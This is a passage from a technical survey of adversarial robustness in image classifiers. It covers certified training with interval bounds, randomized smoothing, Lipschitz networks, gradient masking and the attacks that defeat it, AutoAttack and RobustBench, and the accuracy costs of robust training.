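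The robust model is also subject to the trade-off in the table. Kumano proves that clean accuracy can fall even with infinitely many tasks and examples. In experiments with standard six-layer transformers on two-class image tasks, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 23.8% to 62.4% on Caltech-256, another set of photographs. Clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 78.0% to 74.6% on Caltech-256, though the Caltech-256 difference was no larger than the spread between runs.

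### Boundaries under a shrinking budget

All the proofs that robustness must reduce accuracy use a perturbation budget, ε, large enough to reverse or swamp some useful feature. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) gives a more favourable result for very small budgets. It compares the decision boundary with the lowest robust error to the one with the lowest natural error, without restricting the shape of either. It proves that, within any bounded region, the distance between them is at most a constant times ε if the second boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was ε^(1/(d+2)), which for CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, is about 0.999, almost the full range of a colour value.

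The theorem assumes that the probability of each class changes smoothly across the boundary, with a different class becoming clearly more likely on each side. The staircase data violate this assumption because their labels switch abruptly. The assumption also helps relate distance to accuracy. The two classes are almost equally likely close to the best clean boundary, so a classifier that mislabels a thin layer of inputs there loses very little clean accuracy.

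Bungert and Stinson, whose work Morris and colleagues build on, proved that when several boundaries tie for the lowest natural error, adversarial training approaches the one with the smallest perimeter as the attacker's budget ε shrinks. An attacker can change the classification of any input within ε of the boundary, and for small ε the volume of this layer is proportional to the boundary's length, or to its area in higher dimensions. Dense regions count for more, so adversarial training favors a short boundary that avoids them.

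These guarantees are too loose to predict anything about real images. In the smooth case, the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so the distance bound on CIFAR-10 is about 96 times another constant, whose value is unknown, even though no colour value can change by more than 1. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite data, which requires at least ε^(−1.5d) examples. For CIFAR-10 images at the usual budget, that is more than 10^6,900 examples, while the training set has 50,000.

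## Training for provable guarantees

A certificate is a proof, for one trained network and one input, that no change to the input smaller than a stated distance can alter the network's answer. The theorems about artificial data give no such guarantee for any particular network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) uses "certificate" for the distance itself, which is a lower limit on how far the input lies from the decision boundary.

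A certificate proves that the classifier's label stays the same for every change to an input within a given distance. It holds whether the attacker has the weights or can only query labels. If an image has an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5, every query within 0.5 of it returns the same label, so HopSkipJump's bisection can't find a boundary point any closer, even with a million queries.

PGD training offers no provable guarantee of robustness. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten "eight" that a small network classified correctly after a PGD attack with 200 steps and ten restarts. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same perturbation budget that the network classified as a "two".

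Deciding whether an ordinary network is robust at a given input is NP-complete, and exact methods can take time exponential in the network's size. Developers who want certificates of robustness therefore train the network to make its robustness easy to prove.

### Pushing a box through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues made practical for training, replaces each input with a box containing every version of it that the attacker could produce. It passes the box through the network layer by layer, computing a lower and upper bound on each unit's output.

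Suppose the input is (0.5, 0.3) and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.2, so x₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.5. The first layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. Applying this layer to the centre of the box gives 0.8 and 0.2. Applying it to the half-widths, with each weight replaced by its absolute value, gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for both outputs. Hence h₁ lies between 0.4 and 1.2, and h₂ between −0.2 and 0.6.

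The network then applies a ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in neural networks, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so IBP finds each new range by applying the ReLU to both ends of the old one. The range of h₁ stays the same and that of h₂ becomes 0 to 0.6. In this example, the resulting values of h₁ and h₂ are the logits of the correct class and the wrong class, respectively.

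IBP then assumes the worst of both: the correct logit at its lowest, 0.4, and the wrong one at its highest, 0.6. The training loss combines the clean logits z with these worst-case logits ẑ:

κ · CE(z, y) + (1 − κ) · CE(ẑ, y)

CE is cross-entropy, y is the correct label, and κ sets the balance. An input is certified if the correct class's worst-case logit exceeds that of every wrong class. The input in this example is not certified, even though no attack can succeed. The correct class's worst-case logit is 0.4, which occurs only when x₁ is 0.3, and the wrong class's is 0.6, which occurs only when x₁ is 0.7. An attacker can choose only one value of x₁, and the correct class leads by at least 0.2 whichever value that is.

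| Assumption | Lead of the correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| True worst case | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| IBP | −0.2 | 0.80 |

The gap between the last two rows affects what the network learns. If training halves the weight on x₁ in both formulas, the lead that IBP can prove rises from −0.2 to 0, while the true worst case stays at 0.2. Training therefore pushes the network to rely less on x₁, even though this makes the input no safer and x₁ may be what separates the classes for other inputs. Researchers describe this effect by saying that loose bounds over-regularise. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) note in *CTBENCH* that the error in the bounds grows exponentially with the number of layers.

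Networks can adapt to IBP, but they lose some flexibility. Gowal and colleagues started with a perturbation budget of zero and raised it slowly while lowering κ from 1 to ½, and the bounds became tight enough to prove some predictions robust. Bounding a batch takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, so they could train larger networks than earlier certified methods allowed. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they raised the best certified accuracy for a single network from 21.8% to 32.0%. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, they reached 6.1% at 1/255.

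Several groups have tried to solve this problem with tighter bounds, but networks trained on them usually perform worse. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier researchers attributed this to the loss, which becomes discontinuous and sensitive to small changes in the weights, making it hard to minimize with gradient-based training.

### Mixing bounds with attacks

Later methods no longer require the training loss to be a proof. They leave the proof to a separate program, the verifier, which runs after training and can do much more computation per image. Modern verifiers use branch and bound. Where a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, they treat the two cases separately. In the example, if h₂ is positive, the lead simplifies to 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If h₂ is negative, the wrong logit is zero and the lead is at least 0.4. Both cases are safe, so the verifier can certify an input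 on which IBP failed.

With such a verifier, the training loss only has to produce a network whose robustness the verifier can prove. PGD gives a loss at or below the true worst case and IBP gives one at or above it, so a mixture of the two can be closer to the worst case than either.

- SABR (2023) runs a PGD attack, places a small box around the image it finds, and applies IBP to that box alone. In the example, PGD moves the input to (0.5, 0.1). A box a quarter of the full width, shifted to stay within the budget, gives a loss of 0.64.
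- MTL-IBP (2024) averages the two losses, (1 − α) · PGD loss + α · IBP loss. With α = ½ the example gives 0.70.
- CC-IBP, from the same paper as MTL-IBP, averages the logit differences instead and then computes the loss.
- TAPS (2023) uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so that the two errors partly cancel.

Two methods from 2026 add distillation from a PGD-trained teacher with the same architecture as the student. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss when the student's last internal layer differs from the teacher's. This method, CC-Dist, raised clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%, averaged over six runs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the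 teacher's class probabilities instead. Its method, AD-CERT, replaces the PGD loss in MTL-IBP with the KL divergence between the teacher's output on the clean image and the student's output on the attacked one.

Comparisons between these methods need care because researchers tune their own methods hardest. Mao and colleagues implemented the main methods in a single program, fixed errors in how earlier code normalised the data inside the network, and tuned everything systematically. Nearly every method improved, the older ones most. On MNIST at 0.3, the share of images without a certificate was 8% larger for IBP than for the best newer method in published results, but only 2.5% larger after these changes.

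Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object that even this comparison uses one setting per method, although each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They ran 300 automated trials per method on each benchmark and compared the full range of results. SABR was generally better for high clean accuracy at small perturbation budgets, and MTL-IBP was generally better for the strongest guarantees. At 8/255, all the methods did about equally well, including plain IBP from 2018.

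The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, for a seven-layer network used throughout this literature. The first two rows come from Mao and colleagues. The next three come from Kaulen and colleagues, who list two settings for each method; the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
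| Ordinary | 91.27%, not tested | 91.27%, not tested | 47.96%, not tested |
| PGD | 88.67%, about 0% | 78.71%, about 0% | 46.78%, about 0% |
| IBP | 69.18%, 55.99% | 50.98%, 35.35% | 32.12%, 21.60% |
| SABR | 80.15%, 64.44% | 54.93%, 34.96% | 40.61%, 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87%, 64.54% | 54.18%, 35.27% | 39.75%, 30.67% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59%, 64.43% | 55.18%, 35.05% | 43.86%, 27.61% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21%, 65.08% | 53.69%, 35.84% | 40.06%, 28.19% |

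Melis and colleagues present AD-CERT as the best certified method for ReLU networks on all these benchmarks. But the better-tuned MTL-IBP of Kaulen and colleagues, published the same month, is two and a half points ahead on Tiny-ImageNet. Melis's group also ran CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings and found its certified accuracy more than five points lower on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CC-Dist regains nearly all of those points with De Palma's own settings, so the ranking of AD-CERT and CC-Dist depends largely on who did the tuning.

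All of these numbers are probably a little high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, which they describe as common practice in the field. When they chose settings on separate images, almost every result on CIFAR-10 got worse.

At the larger budget of 8/255, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by about 13 points relative to ordinary training, and AD-CERT lowers it by nearly 38. AD-CERT's additional 25-point loss comes with provable guarantees but not more resistance to standard attacks, which the PGD network withstands about equally often. The "about 0%" in the PGD row means only that the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. At 2/255, plain IBP still loses about 22 points, but the newer certified methods lose only 10 to 12.

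Some inputs seem hard to certify with any method. Mao and colleagues checked six certified MNIST networks at a perturbation budget of 0.3 and found 452 of the 10,000 test digits that none could certify. If the networks failed independently, the expected number would round to zero. The digits may be ambiguous, or the six methods may share a weakness, since all of them rely on IBP. IBP's loose bounds are certainly part of the problem. At small budgets, Mao and colleagues found the highest certified accuracy in the networks that IBP had constrained least. At large budgets that pattern weakened, and relaxing the constraint sometimes lowered certified accuracy.

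### A majority vote under noise

Randomized smoothing produces its certificates using only the network's outputs. The operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in many copies of the input, runs an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, on each copy, and returns the class it predicts most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far an attacker must move the input to change the returned class.

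Suppose that under noise the base classifier picks class A with probability p_A and the runner-up, B, with probability p_B. An attacker who moves the input by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. How many votes A loses depends on where A's region lies. We know only that this region contains a share p_A of the original cloud, so the proof assumes the least favourable arrangement.

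1. Measure position along the attacker's direction in units of σ, with the original input at 0. The noisy copies then follow the standard bell curve. Write Φ(t) for the share of the curve below t, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse.
2. A loses most if its region is everything on the far side from where the attacker is heading, which means everything below Φ⁻¹(p_A). After the shift, its share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).
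3. B gains most if its region is everything at the end the attacker is heading towards. After the shift, its share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ).
4. A still wins as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ is larger than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ.

Solving the last line for r gives the certified ℓ2 radius:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the inverse normal CDF values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. At that distance, each class could have half the votes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the base classifier, because a real classifier could match the worst case used in the proof.

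On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28, more than 40 times the certified radius. An ordinary network classifies such noisy images poorly, so the vote gives a small radius or the wrong class. Most of the work is therefore in training the base classifier, and three kinds of objective are common.

The simplest is noise augmentation: add fresh Gaussian noise to every training image and minimise ordinary cross-entropy. This raises the share of votes for the correct class, but it treats each noisy copy separately. The second kind trains against an attack on the smoothed classifier. For each image, the attack looks for a single change δ that lowers the correct class's average probability over several noisy copies, and the update then minimises

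−log [ (1/m) · Σ p_y(x + δ + ηᵢ) ]

where η₁ to η_m are the noise samples. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook*, a survey from 2022, reports that this gave state-of-the-art ℓ2 radii when it appeared in 2019. Consistency training, which Jeong and Shin proposed in 2020, instead adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the average prediction over the noisy copies and the prediction on each one. The radius depends on how lopsided the vote is, so a network whose answer wavers from copy to copy earns a small certificate even when it is right on average.

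The operator cannot compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so they estimate a cautious lower bound from samples. Even if all 1,000 votes agree, the operator can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is above 0.993, which limits the radius to 1.23 at σ = 0.5. Using 100,000 votes raises the maximum radius only to 1.91. Each vote requires a full pass through the network, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names the time needed for prediction and certification as the method's main weakness. The guarantee is also statistical, and the operator chooses its small chance of error.

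In return, the base classifier can be of any size or design. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified predictions on full-size ImageNet images, which no other certification method could do at the time.

| ℓ2 budget | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the picture, so clean accuracy falls. Later work has surpassed these figures. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reached 71% certified accuracy at a budget of 0.5 by running each noisy picture through a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, before passing it to a standard classifier. They used existing networks without further training.

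### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A third family builds the limit into the network. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than L·r. For a network with a known constant under the ℓ2 norm, the certificate is

(highest logit − second-highest logit) / (√2 · L)

The √2 appears because the attacker can lower one logit while raising another. The certificate takes one pass through the network and needs no verifier or voting. Smoothing can also be understood through a Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues show that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, whatever the base classifier, and that Cohen's radius follows from this.

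A wide gap between logits does not guarantee robustness when the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot an example in which an ordinary ResNet-56 favors the correct class of a CIFAR-10 image by 10.2, but that lead disappears within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

The usual way to get L = 1 is to give every layer a constant of 1, since the constants multiply. Orthogonal matrices work well because they rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Training must then increase the correct logit's lead over the others, for instance with a loss that penalises any lead smaller than √2 · ε. For an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, the lead must be at least 0.2. GloRo (2021) instead adds an "abstain" class, which the network predicts whenever the certified radius is smaller than ε.

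Keeping matrices orthogonal used to be slow, which limited these networks to modest sizes. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) takes each training step along the set of orthogonal matrices instead of correcting the weights afterwards, and replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features. These changes made it possible to train networks with up to two billion weights.

| Data set | ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
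|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Progress has been quick: in 2021 a leading Lipschitz network had 74.6% clean and 61.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 36/255. A clean accuracy of 92.7% is close to what ordinary networks achieve, though the budget is small. Spread evenly over the image, 36/255 changes each colour value by less than one step. It still matters, because the ordinary ResNet-50 of Paiton and colleagues lost almost half its accuracy to a change of 0.1. On ImageNet at a budget of 1, LipNeXt has lower clean and certified accuracy than the smoothed classifier of 2019, but its certificates hold with certainty and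 need only one pass through the network.

Lipschitz designs also do well under the ℓ∞ norm at large budgets. SortNet, from 2022, reached 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. No IBP-based network in the earlier table has a certified accuracy above 36% at that budget. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy was 56.94%, about level with plain IBP and well below the newer methods. Transformers don't fit this family easily because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

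### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only one norm and one distance. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the full range moves every colour value by about 25 steps, three times the usual ℓ∞ budget and an ℓ2 distance of 5.5. Anyone can still recognise the picture, but none of the certificates above covers the change. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption and found that certified training often helped, but not with changes in brightness. Certifying a classifier against rotations, crops or rewordings of a text also requires defining a budget for each.

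How much a guarantee covers depends on the norm, even for small changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ2 radius of 0.64 from the smoothing example guarantees safety against ℓ∞ changes of up to about 3/255, well short of 8/255.

The proof also applies to the mathematical network, not to the program the operator runs, which has rounding errors and may have bugs. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and others, who found exploitable flaws in the published code for GloRo. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that budget. A common shortcut estimates the Lipschitz constant L from below. The certified radius is calculated by dividing by L, so any underestimate makes the radius too large.

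Finally, a certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, whether or not it is correct. The hypothetical detector from the first section passed 60 of its 500 forbidden images without any attack, so an attacker would have no reason to alter them. Certified accuracy counts those 60 as failures, but when the detector is in use, nobody knows the correct labels. The program would still issue certificates for those images, proving that the detector would continue to pass them after any small change.

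## Tests by attackers who can see inside the model

Most robust classifiers have no certificate, so researchers estimate their robustness by attacking them. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). One CIFAR-10 network on their public leaderboard, also called RobustBench, has 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures.

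White-box attacks became the standard test because they can follow the model's gradient, which should give the lowest upper bound on its accuracy under attack. They lose this advantage if the defence makes the gradient useless.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Suppose a developer rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the image enters the network. A tiny change to a value almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Adversarial examples still exist, because 47 rounds to 32 and 49 rounds to 64, so a change of 2 in the image can reach the network as a change of 32. This is called gradient masking, where a model appears robust because the defence has disabled the attack.

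*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. All were presented as resistant to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues built a way around each kind of masking.

- Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attack runs the step normally to compute the network's answer, then replaces it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. For rounding, it can simply pretend that the step does nothing. This technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.
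- Others alter the image or the network at random, so each gradient points somewhere different. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
- A third kind cleans the image by a long repeated computation, through which gradients shrink to nothing or explode. The attack searches only among images that the cleaning would leave unchanged, and so avoids differentiating through it.

Six of the seven defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy within the budgets their developers had chosen. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training. The first, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47%, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in it. The second defence kept 15% at about half the budget.

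Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of gradient masking. It is likely if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, an attack without gradients beats one with them, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. It is also likely if allowing larger changes to the image doesn't help the attacker, or if an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that it isn't proof, because some defences mask their gradients without showing the signs. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete.

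### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. By 2020 many developers were testing their defences with such attacks, but Croce and colleagues report that Tramèr's group still broke several of these defences with better ones. A developer who wants a defence to survive may not look hard enough for the attack that defeats it.

RobustBench lists both a model's result on its standard test and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for it, so it records later cases. One entry is an adversarially trained network with an added block based on differential equations. Its robust accuracy was 71.28% on the standard test, but only 64.20% when the attacker also tried images made against the network without the block. That network has a robust accuracy of 66.56%, so the block seems to have made the standard attack less effective without making the network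 more robust.

MeanSparse, from 2024, is a similar case. It suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, which raised the standard score of one leading network from 73.71% to 75.28% and of another from 71.07% to 72.08%. Attacks using BPDA, a technique that was already six years old, cut those scores to 73.10% and 68.94%, lower than the same networks scored without MeanSparse. The dummy classes described earlier failed in the same way and by much more.

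### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two testers may get different results. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) sought a strong test that needed no tuning. They faulted ordinary PGD for its fixed step size and for its usual loss, cross-entropy, which can make the gradient vanish.

The second fault is easy to reproduce. In the first section's example, the logits were 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "ship". Multiplying them all by 1,000 doesn't change any answer the classifier gives. But the probability of "dog" falls to about e^(−1000), which a computer stores as zero, and the probability of "cat" becomes exactly 1. The gradient of cross-entropy is then zero, and PGD stops. Croce and Hein propose a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

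DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

In the example, this is −(2 − 1)/(2 − (−1)) = −1/3, and the multiplication does not change it. The loss is positive only when the classifier gives a wrong answer.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before.

1. *APGD with cross-entropy.* This version of PGD takes 100 steps, starting with a step size of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and restarts from the best image found so far.
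2. *APGD with the DLR loss.* It aims at up to nine wrong classes, one at a time.
3. *FAB.* It looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, also for up to nine target classes.
4. *Square Attack.* It uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes, keeps those that help according to the network's scores, and stops after 5,000 queries.

Changing the attack's loss function lowered accuracy more than adapting its step size when Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The best fixed-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. With adaptive steps, the averages were 54.00% and 48.53%.

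Croce and Hein ran the full AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### What RobustBench admits

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and only admits classifiers on which the test is likely to be reliable. A classifier must have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop when it classifies. These rules exclude the three kinds of defence that Athalye and colleagues broke. They also exclude randomized smoothing, which has real guarantees, so a defence's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence against it.

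The operators run the tests themselves and require a public paper and, usually, the trained weights. They also flag an entry if Square Attack lowers its accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished, because an attack that doesn't use gradients should find few errors that those attacks missed. A network that keeps only the largest values in each layer prompted this rule. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 18.50%, and running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced this to 7.40%.

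### The cost in clean accuracy

The table lists the entry with the highest robust accuracy from each year that improved on earlier years. Each robust accuracy is the lowest that RobustBench records for that entry. The last column compares the entry's clean accuracy with that of an ordinary network on RobustBench, which is a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 (94.78%) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet (76.52%).

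| Data set and budget | Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | −7.6 |
| | 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% | −5.1 |
| | 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% | −3.7 |
| | 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% | −2.6 |
| | 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | −1.5 |
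| | 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | −1.1 |
| | 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | +1.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 29.22% | −14.0 |
| | 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% | −8.1 |
| | 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 73.76% | 47.60% | −2.8 |
| | 2023 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% | +2.1 |
| | 2024 | ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | +7.4 |

The last row for each data set comes from a paper that tested its own network with AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 transformer is from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues), and the ImageNet transformer, called AdvXL, is from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). RobustBench itself has changed little, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 network first on CIFAR-10.

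Robust networks now classify clean images more accurately than the ordinary networks of a few years ago, but this doesn't mean that robustness no longer reduces accuracy. The robust networks in the later rows are much larger, and many were trained on far more images. Ordinary networks have also improved. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the best ordinary accuracy is 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet. The two newest robust networks are 3.7 and 7.1 points lower, respectively.

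### How much of the gap is due to the objective

The effect of adversarial training is clearest when the network and data stay the same. On ImageNet, RobustBench lists an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 with 64.02% clean accuracy and 34.96% robust accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-50 has 76.52% and 0%, so adversarial training raised robust accuracy by about 35 points and lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points.

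Bunzel attempted this comparison for 184 robust models on RobustBench. The table shows the average difference in clean accuracy, in points.

| Data set and budget | Against the best ordinary network | Against the same or a similar design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
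| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Differences in design thus explain about a third of the apparent accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet. The rest is only a rough estimate of the loss caused by the training objective, because about half of the matches use a stand-in, such as a WideResNet-40-8 for the much larger WideResNet-70-16, and the ordinary accuracies come from papers and code collections with different training methods. The averages also weight old and weak defences the same as new ones. The largest loss on CIFAR-10, 54.8 points, is for the small certified network mentioned at the start of this section.

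The effect of extra training data is harder to isolate. On CIFAR-10, a robust WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images has 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is only 2.3 points below that of an ordinary network of the same design, but the ordinary network was trained without the synthetic images, which might have improved its accuracy too. Neither Wu's group nor the AdvXL team reports an ordinary network with the same size, data and training time as its best robust one, so the accuracy lost to the robust training objective at that scale is unknown.

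Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer with 50 million synthetic images and found that raising the TRADES weight from 2 to 6 lowered its clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and its robust accuracy slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%. In Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiment, a heavier weight had always added some robustness. With enough data and a large enough network, a developer may be able to use a lighter weight and lose less clean accuracy.

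Pretraining seems mainly to save computation. In a comparison by the AdvXL team, a ConvNeXt-L initialized with pretrained weights reached 77.0% clean and 57.7% robust accuracy after 128 million training samples. One trained from scratch reached 78.0% and 58.5% after 384 million. The two networks differ slightly in their first layers, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

### Losses that the average hides

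Robust accuracy varies widely between classes. Croce and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped especially sharply for the "deer" class in ℓ∞-trained networks, but not in ℓ2-trained ones. Unevenness, measured as the standard deviation across classes divided by the average, generally fell as robust accuracy rose. MART was an exception, with noticeably more uneven results than other methods at a similar robust accuracy of about 57%. An operator who cares about one class, such as "forbidden", needs a separate accuracy figure for that class.

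The probabilities also become less informative. Most of the ℓ∞-trained networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities suggested. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. Rescaling the logits removed most of the difference. The ℓ∞-trained networks were also worse at giving low confidence to pictures unlike their training data. Both faults matter for a detector that compares a score with a threshold.

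A network trained against one kind of change may be weak against another. The AdvXL team tested ℓ∞-trained ImageNet networks with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75. The ℓ1 budget lets an attacker move 75 colour values across the full range and leave the rest unchanged.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 2 | ℓ1 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | 73.5% | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
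| Swin-B | 76.2% | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Protection against the unfamiliar attacks improved with scale, but even the largest network scored 24 points lower on the ℓ1 test than on the ℓ∞ test. *Auto-ART* (2026), which introduces a testing program, recommends using attacks under several norms because testing under only one can miss the worst failures.

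Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of natural image corruption, but adversarially trained networks can do worse than ordinary ones on a particular kind. In one RobustBench example, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 74.4% of images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%.

A loss of a few points of accuracy can also matter more in use than on a test set. A robot, for example, acts on every frame it sees, and most frames don't come from an attacker. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Training Is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) that adversarial training caused a net loss in robots' performance. A 2022 follow-up tested newer training methods on driving, navigation and gesture recognition. These methods improved the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but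 the harm from lower accuracy on ordinary inputs still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

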